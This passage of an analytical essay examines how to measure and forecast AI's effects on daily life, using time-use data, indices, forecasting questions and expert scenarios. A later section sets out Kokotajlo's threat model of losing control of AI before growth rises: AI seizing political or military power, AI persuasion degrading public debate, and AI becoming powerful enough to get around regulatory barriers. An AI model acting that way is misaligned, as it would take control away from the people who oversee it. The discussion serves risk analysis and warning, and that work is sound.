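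Random assignment removes this problem. In a trial in India, David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Sumit Shinde randomly assigned data-entry workers to work at home or in an office, and those at home were 18% less productive. A similar trial could randomly give some households an AI agent and not others. It would measure the agent's effect on individual households, but not how wages, prices or expectations would change once every household had one.

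*Spillovers* are effects on the group that is supposed to be unaffected. Suppose AI eliminates 10 of 100 bookkeeping jobs, and the ten people who lose them join 100 existing gardeners. Bookkeeping shrinks by 10% and gardening grows by 10%, so the comparison shows a gap of 20 percentage points, twice the loss in bookkeeping. Spillovers may have affected the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, since some of the growth in less exposed occupations could come from young people who would otherwise have become programmers.

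Spillovers can also hide an effect. If banks used AI to simplify their forms, households that had never used a chatbot would save time too, and comparing them with AI users would understate the saving. If AI cut everyone's working week by ten hours, a comparison of exposed and unexposed groups would estimate an effect of zero. These comparisons are therefore best at detecting AI's early and uneven effects. For a change that reaches everyone, researchers would have to rely more on its timing and on evidence of each step from AI to the change, such as robot sales followed by a fall in cleaning time in the homes that bought robots.

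Even with perfect data, we might not be able to say what percentage of a change is "due to AI". For example, the pandemic triggered the move to home working, but video calls, shared online files and home broadband made it possible, and none of the main tools existed in 2000. The move would probably have taken decades without the virus, and much of it could not have happened without the tools. Each cause was necessary for most of the change, so their shares would add up to more than 100%. It is better to ask how much of the change would have happened by the same date without AI.

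### A dashboard or a single index

Analysts can list the results for several indicators side by side in a dashboard or average them into a composite index. Suppose they call a change transformative when the index is at least 5 years of ordinary change per calendar year. The scores and weights below are hypothetical.

| Area | Score | Equal weights | More weight on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time use | 2 | 25% | 20% |
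| Consumption | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Occupations | 12 | 25% | 40% |
| Living standards | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | | **4.0** | **5.6** |

The change is too small to count if every area has equal weight, but large enough if jobs have more. Either choice is defensible, since equal weights avoid favouring any area, while jobs arguably deserve more weight because they determine how most adults spend the day. Unlike either average, a dashboard shows that occupations are changing twelve times as fast as usual and the rest of life hardly at all.

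A dashboard still needs a rule for reaching a verdict, or people will pick whichever indicator suits them. This case would fail the hypothetical breadth rule, which requires large changes in three of the four areas. That rule is also a form of weighting, since each area counts equally however much it changes. But it prevents one extreme score from deciding the result, and anyone who disagrees can see the separate scores.

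Counting how many indicators show a large change only works if the indicators supply separate evidence. In 2020, Americans' waking time at home rose from 7.6 to 9.7 hours a day, their waking time alone rose from 6.1 to 7.0 hours, and the share who visited a restaurant or bar on a given day fell from 27% to 16%. All three changes followed from people staying at home, so they are not three separate confirmations of a large change. Sharkey found that the rise in time alone between 2003 and 2022 disappeared once he accounted for time at home. Some of the agreement between indicators also arises because the hours in a day are fixed, so less time spent travelling must mean more time spent on something else.

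Averaging indicators reduces random error less when they are correlated. If n indicators are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five indicators with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Correlation also makes simultaneous false alarms more likely. If three indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, all three will give one at the same time 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always move together.

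Closely related measures, such as travel and time at home, tend to move together, so an analyst should group them and count each group as one indicator. Indicators from different surveys and different parts of life are more useful, though a large enough shock can move those together too.

### What counts as transformative

The hypothetical threshold of 5 is arbitrary. One way to choose a better number is to compare with past revolutions. By Voth's central estimate, British men worked 124 minutes a day more in 1800 than in 1760, so their average day changed by at least that much during the Industrial Revolution. The 56-minute change of 2020 was less than half as large, and it came mostly from a temporary emergency.

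The Industrial Revolution sets a high threshold on some measures and a low one on others. For example, agriculture's share of workers fell only half as fast in industrialising England as it later did in the United States. A forecaster could therefore make the threshold high or low by choosing the indicator.

Another approach requires a change to be practically irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the researcher Aviel Verbruggen's definition, in which an irreversible change has long-lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. This excludes lockdowns and wartime rationing. Working from home is harder to classify. It has held steady for several years, but employers could still call people back to the office, so the fact that a change has lasted is weaker evidence of transformation than the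 fact that it can't be reversed.

A change can also be irreversible without being large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which is now so widespread that it is very unlikely to change, even though other layouts may be better. Its adoption was a much smaller change than an industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that claims about levels of transformation are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain".

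Researchers could instead estimate how well a person from an earlier date would cope with daily life. They might list 50 ordinary tasks, such as buying food, getting paid, seeing a doctor and contacting a relative, and estimate how many someone with the skills of 1990 could manage today without help. If that person could do 40, but someone with today's skills could do only 20 of 50 ordinary tasks in 2040, daily life would have become unfamiliar much faster than it did between 1990 and today. This measure doesn't require price data, and it comes close to what people mean by a transformed society.

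A test of whether a newcomer from the past could manage everyday life could fail badly for AI, because the better AI became at helping people, the easier an unfamiliar society would be to live in. A farmer from 1900 would struggle with an online bank account but might do well in a world where he could tell a machine what he wanted. The test would therefore have to record separately whether newcomers could manage a task alone and whether they would recognise how anyone did it.

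One objection is that all these standards are as arbitrary as 30% growth, since nothing special happens at 124 minutes, three years or 20 tasks out of 50. Analysts of daily life also choose their own indicators, baseline and weights, whereas statisticians calculate GDP by an agreed method. Depending on these choices, the rise in home working represents anywhere from 29 to 235 years of ordinary change.

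Any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, including the legal age of adulthood, but it can still be useful if people fix it in advance and apply it consistently. It matters more whether the scale measures the right thing. A growth threshold can be precise and still miss a change in how people live, as it would have in Britain's Industrial Revolution.

Analysts can also rely less on one number by publishing the measured change and testing several reasonable thresholds and baselines. If AI produced 40 years of ordinary change per calendar year in time use, consumption and jobs, and kept doing so for five years, it would count as transformative whether the threshold was 5, 10 or 20. If the result were 6, the verdict would depend on the choice of threshold and baseline, which nobody can show to be correct. Analysts could then conclude only that daily life was changing about six times as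 fast as usual, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it transformative.

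## Forecasting with these indicators, and their limits as a warning

Nobody could prove the prediction "AI will soon free people from housework" wrong, because it doesn't say whose housework, how much or by when. A good forecasting question specifies all three, so a forecaster can estimate how likely the answer is to be yes. Indicators of change in everyday life are much less useful for warning of danger from AI, because household statistics arrive late and the danger might come before daily life changes at all.

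### Turning a claim into a question

One way to test the housework claim is to ask whether Americans will spend an average of 1.70 hours a day or less on household activities in 2035. The average was 1.99 hours in 2025, so it would have to fall by about 17 minutes a day for the answer to be yes. That is nearly three times the smallest change that the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) can reliably detect between two years. The question also needs rules for settling it.

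| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Series | "Household activities", average hours per day, in the yearly ATUS results |
| Population | Everyone the survey covers, aged 15 and over, on all days of the week |
| Threshold | 1.70 hours or less, as published to two decimal places |
| Date | Diaries for 2035, published by the end of 2036 |
| Revisions | The first published figure counts, unless the bureau corrects an error within six months |
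| New method | Use the bureau's estimate on the old basis, or void the question if there is none |
| Missing data | Void the question if the survey ends or covers less than ten months of 2035 |

The last three rules cover corrections to the survey, interviews lost to a government shutdown, and a move online. The first two have already happened, and the third may happen soon.

Voiding a question when the official survey behind it stops can bias a forecast, because surveys may be more likely to stop in a world that AI has changed radically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey in which some of the people who expected the fastest growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure, and some thought the United States might no longer exist. A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities for yes, no and void.

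The question omits whether AI caused the fall because an argument about causes could delay the answer for years. A second question could be whether housework fell further in homes with robots than in similar homes without them.

Letting people's opinions settle a forecasting question is also risky. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements.

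### Building the probability

For AI to reduce housework, it has to become capable of doing chores, households have to adopt it, they have to use it for many chores, and that use has to save time. If H is the current time spent on household activities, the average fall is H × A × I × E:

- A is adoption, the share of people whose homes have the technology.
- I is intensity of use, the share of their housework that they hand over to it.
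- E is the effect, the share of the handed-over time that they really save. It is less than 100% if people have to supervise the robot or start to expect a cleaner house.

The table shows some combinations that might follow if capable and affordable household robots existed by 2030. All the values are illustrative.

| Adoption | Housework handed over | Time really saved | Fall per day | New average | Answer |
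|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 90% | 45 minutes | 1.24 hours | Yes |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 25 minutes | 1.57 hours | Yes |
| 60% | 30% | 90% | 19 minutes | 1.67 hours | Yes |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 11 minutes | 1.81 hours | No |
| 20% | 70% | 90% | 15 minutes | 1.74 hours | No |

Suppose there is a 40% chance that such robots exist by 2030 and, if they do, a 20% chance that adoption reaches 60% rather than 20% by 2035. Suppose also that the high and low values for intensity and effect are equally likely. With high adoption, three of the four combinations of intensity and effect give a yes, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 6%. Adding about 1 percentage point for a fall with some other cause makes it 7%.

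The forecast should count cases in which a high value for one factor makes up for a low value for another. Multiplying only the chances that everything goes well, a common mistake, omits these cases and gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2%. Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. Robots good enough to do most chores would probably sell better than robots that could only wash dishes, so treating the steps as independent would make the answer too low. Sampling error could also change the result, because the third combination passes by less than two minutes and the survey's standard error is about 2.6 minutes.

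The 40% for capability lies between two published estimates. Economists in the institute's survey gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would match a "rapid" scenario, in which robots can do nearly all household tasks faster than people. They gave a 61% chance that it would match either that scenario or a "moderate" one, in which robots can do basic household tasks. Adoption is harder to judge. About half of American adults were using chatbots little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, but only 13% have a robot vacuum after more than two decades.

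The later steps probably deserve more of a forecaster's time than capability does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the survey, finds that most of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will improve. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) also finds that well-known AI forecasters have a much better record on technical progress than on politics and culture, which will influence how people adopt AI.

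AI systems could do some of this work. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A clearly written question about housework can therefore get an expert-level forecast cheaply. But three of the four steps require conditional forecasts, such as how many families would buy a robot if one existed, and Alexander considers it an open question whether AI systems are as good at those.

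### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, presents the most detailed recent scenarios. It models the US economy up to 2030 using a similar chain of assumptions about what share of work tasks AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much each use raises productivity.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
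|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Effect on workers | Unemployment rises by 0.1 points | Cognitive employment falls by 4% | Unemployment reaches 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks as in the modest one, people use it three times as often for those tasks, and each use brings a larger gain. Multiplied together, these three assumptions make AI's direct contribution to productivity about 20 times as large.

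"Cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of American workers. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers from these occupations is unemployed. Wages are 11.5% lower in these occupations and 34% higher in others than they would have been without AI. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Growth of 15.4% would still fall short of Cotra's 20% threshold and of the 19% average that Christiano's four-year doubling requires.

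Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so these are not forecasts. In August 2026, they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. When they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

The model covers occupations and wages but leaves out most of home life. It gives no value to AI's use in unpaid household work and does not allow for rapid progress in robotics. If a million families bought robots that did all their cleaning, the model could not represent the time they saved. It also divides jobs into two groups, so it cannot show a programmer becoming a teacher.

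Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. But in the model, almost all the differences between the three scenarios appear after 2027, so ordinary statistics for 2026 and 2027 would look much the same in each. A year without unusual economic change would therefore be weak evidence for the modest scenario.

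### What experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The economists attributed about half of the fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

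These economists were describing a world in which robots can work in any home and AI can run a business as well as a good chief executive. If they are right about growth, that world would never meet a test for transformation set at 20% or 30% growth. But respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, so the economists may have been imagining robots that few families owned. A forecast of minutes spent on housework would have helped show whether they expected wide use, but the survey concentrated on economic outcomes. The economists were also very uncertain about growth in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

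LEAP covers more of daily life. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American work hours and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's answers to questions about health and well-being from June and July 2026.

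| Outcome (median expert) | Latest figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| Growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |

Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Most groups expected it to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progressed. The panel therefore expects rapid AI progress to affect some living standards enormously and others hardly at all, which is a reason to forecast them separately.

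The panel also predicted that American users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found an average of $124.50 in March. The institute's survey offered people higher amounts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A forecasting question about the value of AI would need to specify the highest offer as well as the year.

None of the headline forecasts from these three projects covers time spent on housework or leisure, or how families divide their spending. LEAP instead asked about AI's overall effect on society, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which places credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts raised their expectations for 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The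 scale comes closer than GDP to what people mean by transformation, but no published statistic could show whether a forecast on it was right.

### Losing control before growth rises

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He is most concerned about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this loss to be gradual, and thinks there is a good chance the point of no return will come years before world output accelerates.

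Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from more capable AI. Each would depend on particular abilities and follow them after some delay. Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume the abilities or the delays would be the same, so he places the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to coincide.

He gives several reasons why growth might come second. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to be cheaper than the workers it replaced, and companies would have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A few very capable systems might be enough to gain political or military power, even if they were extremely expensive to run. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. AI persuasion might also damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage the technology.

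Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still growing at about the pace it had kept since antiquity, and growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to prevent European dominance. Conquest could also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

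Kokotajlo accepts that his argument is not conclusive. The point of no return could also come just as growth accelerates, or years later. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison with conquest, since other historical cases might fit AI better. The comparison also supports a less alarming conclusion. European expansion took about two centuries, and rulers in Asia and Africa could see the ships and forts long before 1700, even though they could have learned little from figures on world output.

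AI can improve a great deal without a visible rise in economic growth. The main argument for expecting growth to give some warning is that progress is usually gradual. AI that could seize power would probably follow weaker AI that was already useful to businesses, so growth should rise at least somewhat beforehand. Kokotajlo describes people who told him that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was nowhere near 8%, so by that reasoning transformative AI by 2032 should now look unlikely. Yet AI's abilities have improved enormously since those conversations. This doesn't prove Kokotajlo right, because AI has not transformed society.

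Gradual progress could also produce warnings that don't show up in growth figures. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable early AI products and small failures alarm people well before the point of no return, but delays in deployment keep growth low. World growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, with no period at around 30% in between. Anyone following AI companies' sales or accidents would have had years of notice, unlike someone waiting for GDP growth to rise.

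### Whether daily life would change any sooner

Kokotajlo's argument applies to most measures of everyday life at least as strongly as to GDP. A government could lose control of its most powerful AI systems while people cooked, commuted and shopped as usual. A survey of households in central Mexico in 1518, the year before Cortés landed, would have found nothing unusual, and one taken five years later would have found catastrophic changes too late to help anyone.

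Household records might have been a more useful signal in Europe. Kokotajlo recommends a history of how quickly colonialism and the exchange of crops and goods reshaped the world economy. The spread of tea, sugar and printed cotton through English homes would have shown that trade was changing, but not that distant peoples were losing their independence.

A few everyday measures relate directly to the dangers of AI. To track the risk of persuasion, we can measure how many people talk to AI companions every day and how many get their news from AI. To track whether people are handing over too many decisions, we can measure the share of purchases that AI agents make on their own and the share of office work that nobody checks. All of these could rise while total hours of work and housework stayed the same.

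For most other measures, a lack of change should reassure people very little. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a point of no return is close, and that time-use data would look normal in 90% of cases if it were close and in 95% of cases if it were not. After seeing normal data, they should lower their estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%, since (0.10 × 0.90)/(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095. Any indicator that rarely moves before the danger arrives will give a similar result.

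### Fast proofs and slow households

AI's abilities can advance well before daily life changes, as recent progress in mathematics shows. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's internal models. The latest American time diaries cover 2025, so they can't show any change in daily life since then.

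Even up-to-date diaries would probably show no effect from these proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October, though he expected some to become useful once people understood the ideas behind them. Mathematicians can check a proof without building anything or changing the public's habits, whereas a household robot needs factories, repairs and a family willing to use it.

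Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this gap is normal. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find safe ways to shorten them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

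Electricity spread slowly through factories, and household appliances took a long time to reach most homes after they were invented. Both examples support the view that new technologies take a long time to spread. Chatbots are a partial exception, since people could start using them immediately on devices they already owned. That suggests organisations will adopt AI most slowly where it requires new equipment, legal approval or a different division of work.

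If Kapoor and colleagues are right, household statistics will change well after AI becomes capable of changing them, but people will have time to see the change coming. Institutional slowness might also hold back some dangerous uses, because it affects armies and governments too. It offers less protection against a danger that involves only a few people with powerful systems. Kokotajlo also mentions the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the barriers. In that case, daily life would change very little for years and then change very suddenly.

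### When the figures arrive

Official statistics add a further delay. Karger and colleagues note that AI is spreading faster than the usual cycles of data collection can capture. The delays below are approximate and assume that no shutdown interrupts the work.

| Source | Usual delay | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company usage data | Weeks or months | Companies choose what to publish and when |
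| Monthly employment survey | About a week after the month ends | Small samples for individual occupations |
| GDP | About a month after the quarter ends | Later revisions can be large |
| American Time Use Survey (ATUS) | About six months after the year ends | Small changes need several years of diaries |
| Consumer spending survey | Nine months or more after the year ends | Free services hardly appear |
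| Human Development Index | About two years | Health and schooling change slowly |

If robots began to reduce housework in January 2030, the first GDP figures for that period would appear in April, but the 2030 time diaries would not be published until mid-2031. Those diaries would clearly show a sudden fall in housework of 19 minutes a day, but researchers could not confirm a fall of 4 minutes until about 2035.

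These delays matter least for recognising a transformation that has already begun, so time diaries, occupational shares and life expectancy suit that purpose alongside GDP. It is worth waiting an extra year to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

For forecasting, a predictable publication date matters more than an early one. ATUS, labour force participation and GDP all work well. Company data are a poor basis for a question about 2035, because a company might change its definitions or stop publishing. Nobody outside Google could repeat its ATLAS study, for example.

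Company data are much more useful for warning. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the company's Economic Index as a measure of how people use AI now. The index can pick up a new use long before it affects national statistics. Payroll records, such as ADP's, are also available relatively quickly. But both sources depend on people already using AI at work, so neither would reveal a dangerous ability that a company had not yet released.

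The earliest evidence of such an ability would come from testing the AI systems, before release if possible. Kokotajlo also suggests watching whether AI has caused smaller failures that people can learn from, how concerned people are about the risks, and whether a few projects control the most capable systems. He admits these conditions are hard to define precisely, so they would make poor forecasting questions until someone wrote clear rules for them. But they could change while there was still time to act.
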